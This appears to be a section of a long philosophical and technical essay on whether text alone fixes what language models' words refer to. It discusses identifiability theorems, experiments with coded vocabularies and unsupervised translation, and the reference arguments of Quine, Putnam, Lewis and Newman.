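When no token labels the hidden variable, we can append a question such as "Is the writer being sarcastic?" to the text and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as in the definition of relational linearity. The resulting number is the same for all equivalent models, so the token argument extends to anything a question can express. The number measures how text tends to continue after such a question, so it tracks sarcasm only as well as the answers in that text do. It also depends on the word "sarcastic", which is another string from the vocabulary.

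### English in code

Suppose we replace each token in the vocabulary, wherever it appears, with its own meaningless code. The four words of the toy model could become "1fv0sywi", "eq2op3te", "tqsqil2h" and "khdo5zof". Marconato and colleagues use these strings to point out that the linear properties they study could hold for any collection of strings, meaningful or not.

Write π for the replacement. A model of the coded text can use the same vectors as before:

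f̃(π(x)) = f(x) and g̃(π(y)) = g(y).

The coding leaves every dot product unchanged, so the coded token π(y) has the same probability after the coded context π(x) as y had after x. In the coded version of the context with f = (2,1), the log-odds of "1fv0sywi" over "eq2op3te" are 2. The difference between the vectors of these two tokens is parallel to the difference between the vectors of "tqsqil2h" and "khdo5zof". Someone who had only the coded text could find the direction that raises the log-odds of "1fv0sywi" over "eq2op3te" and name it after those strings. The name would be as invariant as "the direction that favours male words", but it would give no information about men or women.

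Similarly, a tokenizer converts each token to its number in the vocabulary before a real network receives it, so the letters of "king" never enter the computation. The person reading the output converts the numbers back into words and supplies their meanings.

The linear theorem assumes that both models have the same vocabulary, so it does not apply to the English model and the coded one. For models with different vocabularies, Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar equivalence holds for the tokens they share, under suitable conditions on the next-token probabilities. English and coded English share no tokens, so the conjecture would not apply to them either. Even when vocabularies overlap, the same string can have different uses. For example, "pain" is a word in both English and French, but in French it means "bread". The conjecture's conditions would have to account for such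 cases.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this thought experiment in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained language models on ordinary English mixed with a coded copy, made by adding the vocabulary size to every token number. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), which used the same kind of copy, describes the two languages as having the same syntax, semantics and distribution. A reader with only the coded text could study its distribution but could not check that "1fv0sywi" means king.

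Gaber and colleagues also inserted invented facts, such as that "Arqous" is a spice made from celery stalks, and varied how often each fact appeared in each language. They measured how much an appearance in one language helped the model answer questions in the other, as a percentage of the help from an appearance in the language of the question. The result was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion, both of which they treat as indistinguishable from zero.

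The two sets of token vectors nevertheless had similar shapes. On a scale where 0 is the level of a random pairing and 1 means identical, the average cosine similarity between a token and its coded copy was 0.012 in the smaller model. After the researchers fitted a linear map to 80% of the frequent token pairs, the similarity for the remaining 20% rose to 0.56. So the model had learned much the same structure twice without connecting the two versions, and the researchers needed a list of matching pairs to connect them.

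The transfer of facts rose to 59.9% when the two languages shared the most frequent 2% of tokens, which make up about half of running text. But the shared tokens had to play the same role in both languages. In another run, both languages used the same set of token numbers, but one language's numbers were shuffled, and the transfer was again −2.6%. Shared tokens can therefore connect two bodies of text if someone has already lined up their uses.

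### Working out the code from patterns of use

The strongest objection to the coded vocabulary example is that the code can be broken. In a long enough text, few ways of assigning English words to the codes would produce anything resembling English, so the pattern of use might determine which word each code stands for.

In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) studied models that start without knowing the identity of any token. Such a model assigns the same probability to a text and to every version of it made by consistently substituting symbols, such as "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke". It can be built by averaging the probabilities that an ordinary model assigns to all these versions. As the text gets longer, substitutions that would turn it into improbable English count for less in the predictions. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability,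 the average difference between this model's predictions and the true probabilities falls below any chosen ε once the text has about d/ε⁴ tokens, where d is the vocabulary size and logarithmic factors are omitted.

They also trained such a network on individual characters. After 511 characters its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. To test whether its internal vectors encoded the cipher, they trained a small additional network to translate those vectors into the real letters. On enciphered English, the additional network recovered the key with an average precision of 99.6% by the end of the text. The experiment shows that the pattern of letters contains almost all the information needed to break the cipher. But the additional network learned the translation from ordinary text in which the real letters were available.

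The theorem also does not guarantee that the code will be broken. Its proof relies on the fact that a new token usually either helps to identify the code or has about the same probability under all the codes that remain plausible. Several codes can therefore remain plausible without making the predictions worse. Suppose that exchanging all male and female words, such as "he" with "she" and "king" with "queen", turned every English text into an equally common one. Coded text could then never reveal which string was "king" and which was "queen", but this ambiguity would not make a model's predictions any worse. Real English does not have this exact symmetry, because the words differ in frequency and in which words appear around them, and these differences make it possible to break the code.

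### Word translation without a dictionary

Matching English to Spanish is a harder test than matching English to a coded version of itself. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues started with 300-dimensional word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. They looked for a rotation that would align the English vectors with those of the other language. To find it, they trained a network to distinguish the rotated English vectors from the foreign ones, while adjusting the rotation to make this as difficult as possible. They then used pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary to improve the rotation.

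The method chose translations for 1,500 English test words from 200,000 candidates. Its first choice was correct 81.7% of the time in Spanish and 74.0% in German, while a rotation fitted with a dictionary of 5,000 words scored 81.4% and 73.5%, so the arrangement of the vectors was as useful as the dictionary for these two languages. The method scored lower than the fitted rotation in Russian (44.0% against 51.7%) and Chinese (32.5% against 42.7%).

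In a test on English and Italian, accuracy was 66.2% with vectors from Wikipedia but 45.1% with vectors from general web pages. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of this kind of difference to the choice of text. Articles in different Wikipedias cover similar subjects, which makes patterns of word use unusually easy to compare across languages.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the method on more languages. They compared it with a version that starts from words with the same spelling in both languages:

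| From English to | Correct without any pairs | Correct with identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

The method failed even for English and Spanish when the two sets of vectors were trained under less similar conditions. Accuracy was close to zero when one set was trained on, say, parliamentary debates and the other on medical documents. It was exactly zero when the sets were trained with different algorithms, although both used Wikipedia.

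These failures do not prove that the information was missing. In about one run in ten, a different random start brought Estonian, Finnish and Greek up to the level of Turkish, which suggests the method often failed to find a match that existed. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) likewise attributes scores of 0% for distant pairs such as English and Japanese to poor starting points. The review *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a later method that aligns even English and Finnish.

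But English and German don't match exactly, as English and coded English do. Søgaard and colleagues linked the ten most frequent English nouns to their nearest neighbours among the ten, and did the same for their German translations. The two networks had different shapes, so no relabelling could turn one into the other. The pattern of use can therefore single out a best translation for many words, but only approximately, and only when the two bodies of text are similar enough.

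### Translating between the vectors of different models

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for whole passages of text, using models that turn a passage into a single vector for purposes such as search. The method, vec2vec, trains networks to translate one model's vectors into another's without any passages encoded by both. It requires that translated vectors be hard to tell from real ones, that translating a vector there and back return the original, and that translation preserve the dot products between passages' vectors.

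Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages from each model, with no passage in both sets, and kept the best of several training runs. They then tested it on batches of 8,192 new passages, checking whether each translated vector was closest to the same passage's vector in the second model. For 14 pairings of models built on different base networks, the translated vector was closest to the right one 82% to 100% of the time, while untranslated vectors almost never matched.

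All these passages came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, the same 14 translators chose the right record between 1% and 60% of the time, which is far above chance but often not very useful. The method also needs a lot of data. In one pairing, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the first model but only 1% with 10,000. These results are good evidence that different models arrange English passages in similar ways, but weaker evidence that one arrangement covers every kind of text.

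### A match with text that someone already understands

In each of these experiments, the meanings came from material that somebody could read. Jha and colleagues assume that the first model is unknown but they can give any text to the second. They can translate an unknown vector, compare it with the second model's vectors for descriptions of various topics, and conclude that the original passage was about, for example, a particular disease. If nobody could read the descriptions, the same calculation would show only that one unknown string was near another.

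The same goes for word translation. Someone who knew neither Spanish nor English could run the program of Conneau and colleagues and learn that "rey" corresponds to "king", without learning that either word has anything to do with rulers. Decoding "1fv0sywi" would likewise show that it has the same role in the coded text as "king" has in English. An English speaker would learn a lot from this, because they already know what "king" means.

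The second body of material need not be text. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match categories of images with words without using captions. They averaged the image vectors in each category and looked for the assignment of words that best preserved the similarities between categories. This can work because cats, for example, are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes in both vision and language models. With 33 vision models and 27 language models, they found better-than-chance matches for many sets of categories. Accuracy varied greatly between sets, and they developed a way to select sets likely to succeed. They say that success is not guaranteed for an arbitrary set.

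A match of this kind would connect the word "cat" to photographs of cats, which is closer to a link with the world than a Spanish translation is. But that link depends on a camera having photographed real cats, and text alone provides no such connection. Even a perfect translation between English and Spanish would only pair words with words, and it would remain perfect if someone systematically swapped the things the paired words refer to.

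## Quine and Putnam on permuting what words refer to

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we can systematically swap what words refer to without changing anything that speakers say or accept as true. If they are right, even a complete record of how people use a language, with every true sentence marked as true, would not determine what its words refer to.

### Rabbits and their parts

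In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist translates this as "rabbit", then finds that the locals answer yes to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in sight and no otherwise. But whenever a rabbit is in sight, so are undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still joined to a head. If "gavagai" referred to those parts, the locals would give the same answers. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

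The linguist could point at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would favour rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts, but only if the local expression used in the question means "is the same as". If it means "belongs to the same animal as", the locals should say yes even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts. Quine returned to the example in "Ontological Relativity" (1968), where he held that reference is *inscrutable*, meaning that no fact about speakers' behaviour favours one translation over another if other expressions are translated differently to compensate.

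Quine also had a more general method, which uses what he called proxy functions. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes Quine's later definition of a proxy function as any "explicit one-to-one transformation" of the objects we suppose to exist. The lecture notes *Ontological relativity II* (2019) give the example of a function that sends each object to the rest of the world. "Harry" then refers to the world without Harry, and "is tall" applies to whatever is left when we take a tall thing away from the world. "Harry is tall" is still true, because the world without Harry is one of the things that "is tall" now applies to.

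A rabbit has many parts, so no one-to-one function replaces rabbits with their parts. To interpret "rabbit" as referring to rabbit parts, the linguist also has to reinterpret words such as "same" and "one", which keep their usual interpretation under a proxy function.

### Putnam's permutation argument

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam used permutations against the view that our words correspond to the objects of a mind-independent world in one definite way. His argument runs as follows:

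1. Unless the mind has magical powers, only operational and theoretical constraints can fix what words refer to. Operational constraints tell us which sentences to accept in the light of experience, and theoretical constraints, such as simplicity, tell us which theories to prefer.
2. These constraints determine at most which sentences are true.
3. For any assignment of referents to words, other assignments make exactly the same sentences true.
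4. Therefore, nothing determines which assignment is the right one.

The philosopher Azzouni notes that Putnam always discusses the two kinds of constraint before he permutes anything. The argument depends on these constraints, because the permutation establishes only the third step, which is a theorem of logic.

A small example contains the whole proof. Suppose the world consists of a cat, a mat and a tree, whose names are "Nana", "Mat" and "Oak". The language has two predicates, "is a cat" and "is on", and the cat is on the mat. Let h be the map that sends the cat to the tree, the mat to the cat and the tree to the mat. We apply h to everything the words stand for:

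| Expression | Old interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | the cat | the tree |
| "Mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "Oak" | the tree | the mat |
| "is a cat" | true of the cat only | true of the tree only |
| "is on" | relates the cat to the mat | relates the tree to the cat |

"Nana is on Mat" is true on the new interpretation because "is on" now relates the tree to the cat. "Oak is a cat" is false on the old interpretation because the tree is not a cat, and false on the new one because "is a cat" is not true of the mat. To show that every other sentence keeps its truth value too, we start with the simplest sentences and build up:

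- **Names with predicates.** Because h never sends two objects to the same place, a predicate is true of an object on the old interpretation exactly when it is true of the object's image on the new one. The same goes for pairs of objects and for "is identical to".
- **"Not", "and" and "or".** The truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts, which have not changed.
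- **"Everything" and "something".** Take any condition F, however complex. An object x meets F on the old interpretation exactly when h(x) meets it on the new one. As x runs through the three objects, so does h(x). So everything meets F on one interpretation exactly when everything does on the other, and likewise for something.

Three objects have six permutations, so this language has at least six assignments of referents with the same true sentences. The same proof works for any number of objects. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) gives a simplified version of the general proof from the appendix to Putnam's book.

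The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* works through a similar case with three sprinters and the predicate "is Jamaican". It uses the philosopher Tim Button's description of shuffling the objects while leaving the labels where they are. It then replaces the sprinters with the numbers 3, 4 and 5, which shows that the new referents need not come from the original domain.

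The new interpretation still works when the cat moves, because the new relation can change in step with the old one. Under the new interpretation, "is on" relates h(a) to h(b) exactly when a is on b in the ordinary sense. If the cat climbs the tree, "Nana is on Oak" becomes true on both interpretations. In Putnam's own example, "A cat is on a mat" has the same truth value on both interpretations in every possible world, although in the actual world the new one makes "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" to trees. The changes to names and predicates cancel, much as the matrix M and its inverse transpose cancel in a dot product.

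### Causes and "just more theory"

An obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. On this *causal theory of reference*, operational and theoretical constraints are not the only things that can determine what a word refers to.

Putnam answered that the causal theory is itself a set of sentences, which we can add to everything else we believe before permuting again. The sentence "'Nana' refers to the thing that causes people to say 'Nana'" will still be true, because "refers" and "causes" will now stand for different relations. In his view, the causal theory is "just more theory", and adding theory never narrows down the interpretations.

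Following Michael Devitt, Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. The causal theory requires each word to refer to the thing with the right causal connection to its use, not that an interpretation make the theory's own sentences true. The permuted interpretation makes those sentences true but violates the requirement, because it assigns "Nana" to a tree that had no part in anyone's use of the name.

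A supporter of Putnam can ask what "causal connection" refers to in Lewis's reply, and then ask the same about every word in the answer. Lewis concedes that no one can win a debate for determinate reference if the sceptic may keep asking this, but he points out that the reply may still be true. If causal connections fix reference, they also fix what "causal connection" refers to, whether or not anyone can prove it to a sceptic.

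Lewis's distinction seems right, and it is enough to block Putnam's conclusion, but it does not show that causes, or anything else, fix reference. Lewis inferred that something must because he found the alternative incredible. He also accepted that speakers cannot fix reference by deciding to, since anything they said or thought about how their words refer really would be just more theory.

### Reference magnetism

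Lewis took Putnam's argument to refute a view he called global descriptivism. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, because the words in the description already refer to something. Global descriptivism applies this method to the whole vocabulary at once, so that words refer to whatever makes our total theory true. But any world that contains enough things can make any consistent theory true in this way, as Max Newman had pointed out in 1928. Something besides the truth of the theory must therefore limit what words refer to.

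Although Lewis defended the causal theory against Putnam, he preferred a different constraint, suggested by G. H. Merrill. On this view, now called reference magnetism, classes that follow objective similarities in nature are more *eligible* as referents. Lewis ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above "grue" things, an invented class that mixes green and blue things according to when someone first observes them. The fundamental properties of physics rank highest, and other properties rank lower the longer their definitions in terms of the fundamental ones. For Lewis, the correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of referents against the truth of our beliefs.

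Suppose h swaps every man with some woman. "Male" would refer to women, a class as eligible as men. But "bearded" would apply to the women h pairs with bearded men, and these women may have nothing else in common. Over thousands of predicates, the permuted interpretation would be far less eligible than the ordinary one. Magnetism therefore excludes nearly all permutations, unless the world has a symmetry that maps natural classes to natural classes.

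Lewis's proposal does much less against Quine. Lewis admits in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all. His view also requires a ranking of classes that exists in nature itself, an idea Putnam called "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists already claim to discover which properties are fundamental.

Eligibility resembles the sparsity assumption in Concept Component Analysis, since both select one of many equally accurate descriptions by a standard that doesn't come from the data. However, sparsity is an assumption researchers make about the data, while eligibility, if Lewis is right, helps determine what words refer to whether or not anyone knows about it.

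Tim Button and Sean Walsh consider the argument in mathematics in their book *Philosophy and Model Theory* (2018). They call the method of carrying a structure along a one-to-one map the push-through construction. Their target is someone who believes that numbers exist independently of us but is "moderate", meaning that they claim no special faculty for perceiving numbers. *Determinacy of Reference, Schematic Theories, and Internal Categoricity* adopts the same starting point. The permutation argument is stronger for "seven" than for "cat" because numbers do not cause anything, so a causal theory cannot explain how "seven" refers to one number and not another. Button and Walsh regard this as a challenge to the moderate position, not as proof that nobody ever refers to anything.

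### Hidden states, tokens and objects

Exchanging the hidden states behind a text, encoding its tokens, and permuting the objects its words stand for are easy to confuse, because each leaves some pattern unchanged. They differ in what moves and in whether anyone could notice from the text:

| What moves | Does the text change? | What identifiability theorems assume or conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | No | Theorems about hidden variables try to recover these, often only up to a permutation |
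| Tokens | Yes | The linear theorem assumes that both models have the same tokens |
| Objects that tokens stand for | No | No theorem mentions them |

Identifiability theorems therefore address only the exchange of hidden states. Someone may break a code that replaces tokens with other tokens by studying how they are used, but Putnam's permutation changes what words refer to without changing the text. "Cat" is as frequent as before and has the same neighbours, so no amount of text could reveal that it now refers to cherries.

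Putnam's permutation argument holds that even a list of all the true sentences would not determine what words refer to. A next-token predictor models a distribution over texts, which provides less information than such a list because it does not mark which sentences are true. The distribution is therefore compatible with every assignment of referents, including those that make true sentences false.

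Putnam also allows a wider class of transformations than the linear theorem does. His h can be any one-to-one map of the objects onto themselves, while the theorem's maps must be linear. They differ because Putnam reinterprets the predicates along with the names, whereas the theorem keeps the scoring rule fixed. If we could reinterpret the scoring rule too, we could cube every coordinate of the context vectors and have the new rule take cube roots before computing the dot product. The predictions would stay the same even though cubing is not linear. The theorem excludes this by requiring both models to use the ordinary dot product.

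Holding the predicates fixed has a similar effect on Putnam's argument. Suppose "is a cat" must remain true of the cat only, and "is on" must still hold only of the cat and the mat, in that order. Then h must map the cat and the mat to themselves, which leaves the tree to map to itself too, so all the names keep their original referents.

In a neural network, the computer carries out the multiplication whatever anyone calls it. Putnam asks what could make "is on" refer to its usual relation in the same way. Two proposed answers are causal connections and eligibility.

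### Words with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) compares an ant trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a text message containing the same words from Luke, a logic student. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke has still said something false about Peano, even though his only information about him is wrong, while the ants have said nothing.

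Luke's beliefs cannot explain why his word refers to Peano, because his only substantial belief fits Gödel. *Externalists* about reference, including Saul Kripke and Putnam in 1975, explain it by the word's history. Luke took the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. In Putnam's best-known example, the inhabitants of a planet called Twin Earth use "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Even before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, their word referred to XYZ and ours to H₂O.

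Mandelkern and Linzen use this account against the argument that language models receive only strings, and that strings alone cannot determine reference. The strings in the training data have histories. People wrote "Peano" in them because of a chain of earlier uses that began with the man himself, and the model's use of the name may inherit its reference from that chain. To make this plausible, they imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. If he learns to converse normally, most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, and they leave open whether a model can belong to a community of speakers as Luke does.

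Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, defends the stronger conclusion that names in a model's output refer. The main obstacle is Kripke's condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has no such intention, so their new use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, but argues that the condition is meant to keep new uses of a name continuous with old ones, and that training does this by making the model use names as the texts do.

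If the externalists are right, reference depends on facts that theorems about text distributions don't cover. Suppose that Earth and Twin Earth produced exactly the same texts, and that an engineer on each planet trained a model on them from the same starting weights. The two models would have identical weights, yet "water" would refer to H₂O in the Earth model's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth model's. Reference would then not be a property of a single set of weights, let alone an invariant of an equivalence class of models. Even a theorem that determined every weight from the predictions would not determine what the model's words refer to.

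### Objections to the historical account

Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* argues that a word's history is too coarse to determine what the word refers to. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since people on Earth never encountered XYZ. But every sample of water they encountered also contained oxygen, so the history of the word involves oxygen as much as H₂O. Appealing to experts does not solve the problem, because chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment. Ostertag also stresses that Kripke's chains consist of intentions to preserve reference, and doubts that models have such intentions.

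Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, criticizes Koch's substitute for those intentions. Green doubts that models use words in just the same way as their sources, since a person may call a beach ball red because they can see it. Green's alternative relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a particular language. Someone can do this with a Swahili sentence without understanding it, and the sentence keeps its usual meaning. Green thinks that models meet this undemanding condition because their output is sensitive to grammar. This account covers every kind of word, but it assumes that the words already have a meaning in the language, which Putnam's argument puts in doubt.

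Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the externalist examples come from a narrow part of the vocabulary, mainly names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what object the history of "democracy" begins with, or what "here" refers to when a model produces it. A model's tokens also may not be words. One tokenizer divides "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and people do not use "lessness" to refer to anything. More fundamentally, Baggio and Murphy hold that it is people who refer, not words. On that view, a model's output is true or false only relative to a reader's interpretation.

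Ostertag's objection applies to human speech as well as to models, which is a reason to add another constraint to history. One candidate is the truth of what people say. History limits "water" to things that were present when people used the word. Oxygen was present too, but "Water fills the lakes" would be false if "water" referred to oxygen. A permutation cannot make the sentence true by changing what "lakes" refers to, because history also limits "lakes". Quine's rabbit parts are harder to exclude. They were present whenever rabbits were, and the same sentences stay true if we also reinterpret "same" and "one", which history does not connect to any particular objects.

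## Bare structure and Newman's objection

Text may show how the things that words refer to are related without determining what those things are. Someone who accepts Putnam's argument could therefore claim more modestly that identifiability theorems recover the structure of whatever lies behind the text, but not what has that structure. The main objection is that this claim has almost no content.

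The mathematician Max Newman raised the objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), which starts by defining sameness of structure. A set A with a relation R has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if we can pair off their members so that R holds between two members of A exactly when S holds between their partners in B. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots whenever those people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

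### Pitches, railways and numbers

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that all we know about the world beyond our perceptions is its structure. When we hear notes of different pitches, we may assume that their causes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but we can't know what that respect is. Newman compares this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

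Rudolf Carnap wanted to describe all of science in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes the best-known illustration from his *Aufbau* (1928), a map of the Eurasian railways that shows stations and the lines between them but no names or distances. To name the stations, we compare the map with the real network. We might find twenty junctions where eight lines meet, and then count the stations from each of them to the next junction along each line. Hardly any two would match in all eight numbers. If two stations matched in every railway connection, we could try other relations, and if no scientific relation distinguished them, Carnap thought that there was no objective difference between them. He defined the visual field in the same spirit, as the only sense with five dimensions, two for place and three for colour. (The definition fails on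 his own assumptions, because the usual definition of dimension gives zero for any finite set of experiences.)

Paul Benacerraf's article "What Numbers Could Not Be" (1965) makes a similar point about arithmetic. Mathematicians can define the numbers as sets in more than one way. If each number is the set of all smaller numbers, 1 is a member of 3, but if each number after 0 is the set containing only the number before it, 1 is not a member of 3. The theorems of arithmetic are true on both definitions, and nothing in arithmetic favours either. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets, and that arithmetic describes the structure shared by every series that could serve as the numbers.

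### Newman's argument

Suppose all we know about the world is that its parts stand in some relation with the structure W. Let B be any system with that structure, such as a drawing of dots and lines, and let S be its relation. If the world has as many parts as B, we can pair them off however we like and define a relation R on the world by the rule

R(x, y) holds exactly when S(partner of x, partner of y) holds.

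The world has the structure W under R because we defined R that way. The existence of such a relation therefore follows from the number of parts in the world, and knowing that it exists adds nothing to knowing how many parts there are.

Suppose four people form a ring in which each knows exactly two others. Any four teacups also form a ring, under the relation that holds only between the first and second, second and third, third and fourth, and fourth and first.

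This isn't a problem for arithmetic, which isn't about any particular collection of things, but it is fatal to Russell's account of physics. Newman's example is whether matter consists of atoms, which he regards as a question about structure that scientists have to answer with evidence. On Russell's account, the answer would be yes for any world with enough parts. Demopoulos and Friedman likewise conclude in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that our knowledge of the unobserved world can't be purely structural, because we discover the world's structure rather than stipulate it.

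Newman's argument also applies when a theory keeps some of its ordinary vocabulary. A scientific theory's Ramsey sentence keeps the observational terms and replaces every theoretical term with a variable, so that "electrons repel each other" becomes "there are things of some kind that stand in some relation to each other". By Newman's argument, if the theory is consistent, its Ramsey sentence is true whenever the theory's observational consequences are true and the world contains the right number of things. The Ramsey sentence therefore adds almost nothing to those consequences except a constraint on how many things there are.

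### Natural relations and observed relations

Calling the relation between the teacups artificial doesn't answer Newman's objection. He considers a rule that excludes "fictitious" relations, meaning those that we can define only by listing the things they relate. But once we have used a map to name the world's parts, we can define new relations in terms of the names. If four events are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the others and links no other pair. This relation is trivial, but the rule allows it because we can define it without listing the things it relates.

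One could instead require the relation to be "important". Newman objects that we know only which things the competing relations relate, so we cannot compare their importance. Importance would have to be a basic feature of the world, which he thought absurd. Carnap accepted something like it. He saw that rearranging the elements of experience would give other relations with the same structure as his basic one, and he excluded them by requiring a "founded" relation, one that corresponds to something we can experience. He suggested treating "founded" as a term of logic. But logical terms apply equally to all systems with the same structure, so a logical term cannot distinguish between them, as "founded" was meant to. Lewis's reference magnetism also relies on a distinction between natural and artificial classes, but Lewis openly treats this distinction as a fact about the world.

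Newman's own solution was to admit that we know at least one relation directly. He suggested causal proximity, which holds between events that are next to each other or overlap. The claim that events have the structure W *under this relation* could be false, so it has content. But this solution is incompatible with the view that we know only structure, and Newman pointed out that it raises the question of why we should know this one thing directly and no others.

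Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that his own published statements were "either false or trivial". He added that he had always assumed that perceived events can overlap with unperceived ones, and that we can perceive overlap. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that this assumption was enough to answer the objection. Demopoulos and Friedman are less satisfied, because Russell never explained how we could be acquainted with a relation that extends beyond our perceptions. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed text of the letter is missing a crucial "not".

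*Is structure not enough?* (2003) offers a different defence, arguing that Newman's charge of triviality does not show that structural claims are uninformative. This is plausible when the claims concern things we can identify independently, but much less so when they state only that some relation exists.

### Erasing the names from a language model

For a language model, we can observe the relevant relation by running the model on a context x and reading off the probability of a token y. The equivalence class of a next-token predictor is therefore more than bare structure, as long as we know which contexts and tokens its vectors belong to.

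Suppose the toy model has only two contexts, A with the vector (2,1) and B with the vector (1,2). The logits are:

| Context | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

With the names in place, the table contains definite facts about words. For example, "king" is about 7.4 times as probable as "queen" in context A. These facts hold in every equivalent model, and they could easily have been different.

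If we erase the names but remember that the numbers are logits, we have something like Carnap's railway map. We can find the word that is most probable in both contexts and the word that is least probable in both. But swapping the two rows and the two middle columns gives the same table, so we can't tell "queen" from "man", just as we can't tell apart two stations with the same connections. A third context with the vector (−1,2) and the logits 1, −3, 3 and −1 would distinguish them. Real text has so many contexts that most words probably have a unique position, which is why someone with readable text for comparison might be able to decode a coded vocabulary.

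If we also forget that the numbers are logits, only their arrangement is left. Newman's objection then applies in full, because we can give two plates and four spoons the same arrangement by assigning the numbers to plate-spoon pairs as we like.

Linear structure can be trivial even if we keep the names of the contexts. N generic context vectors in d dimensions have Nd − d² numbers that are the same in all equivalent models, or none if N is at most d. When there are none, the linear structure of the contexts tells us only that there are N of them and that their vectors are independent, which is close to Newman's result. Contexts A and B are an example, since 2 × 2 − 2² = 0. If we add the differences between "woman" and each of the other three words, six numbers are the same in all equivalent models, namely the log-odds of those three words against "woman" in the two contexts. Everything we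 know about A and B therefore comes from their relation to the tokens.

When N is larger than d, the contexts have some structure of their own. The third context's vector, (3,3), is the sum of the vectors for A and B, and the same relation holds in every equivalent model without biases. The log-odds between any two words in the third context are therefore the sum of their log-odds in A and B. This is a substantial claim about three particular contexts, but the claim that *some* three things have vectors related this way is trivial, because we can assign such vectors to any three things.

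Claims about the hidden causes of text are more exposed to Newman's objection, because nobody observes those causes. Consider the claim that some hidden states exist which make the context and the next token independent. We can always find such states by giving every context a state of its own. Let p(x | c) be 1 if c is the state for x and 0 otherwise, and let p(c) and p(y | c) be the probabilities of that context and of y after it. Then

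Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x, y).

The claim is therefore true of any text if we allow enough states. It has content only if we limit their number, and it then means that this many states are enough. Like a Ramsey sentence, it keeps the observable terms, here the contexts and tokens, and requires only that something unobserved fit them. Theorems that recover hidden variables need stronger assumptions, such as sparsity or independence, to rule out trivial solutions, as the restriction to "important" relations was meant to do for Russell.

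### Meaning as position in a state space

Philosophers and cognitive scientists had a related dispute about much smaller networks. In 1989, Paul Churchland argued that a neural network represents similar meanings with activation vectors that are close together. A network that recognises faces, for instance, might place each face in a space with dimensions such as nose width, so that faces close together look alike.

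Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that comparing concepts by position works only within a single space. To say that my concept of a dog and yours have similar positions, we must first know that the two spaces are the same, which requires them to have the same dimensions. But determining whether two dimensions have the same meaning is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

Laakso and Cottrell replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998; longer version published in 2000) that we can compare networks without identifying their dimensions. They give two networks the same stimuli, measure the distance between every pair of activation vectors in each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of units, because each pair of stimuli has one distance in each network.

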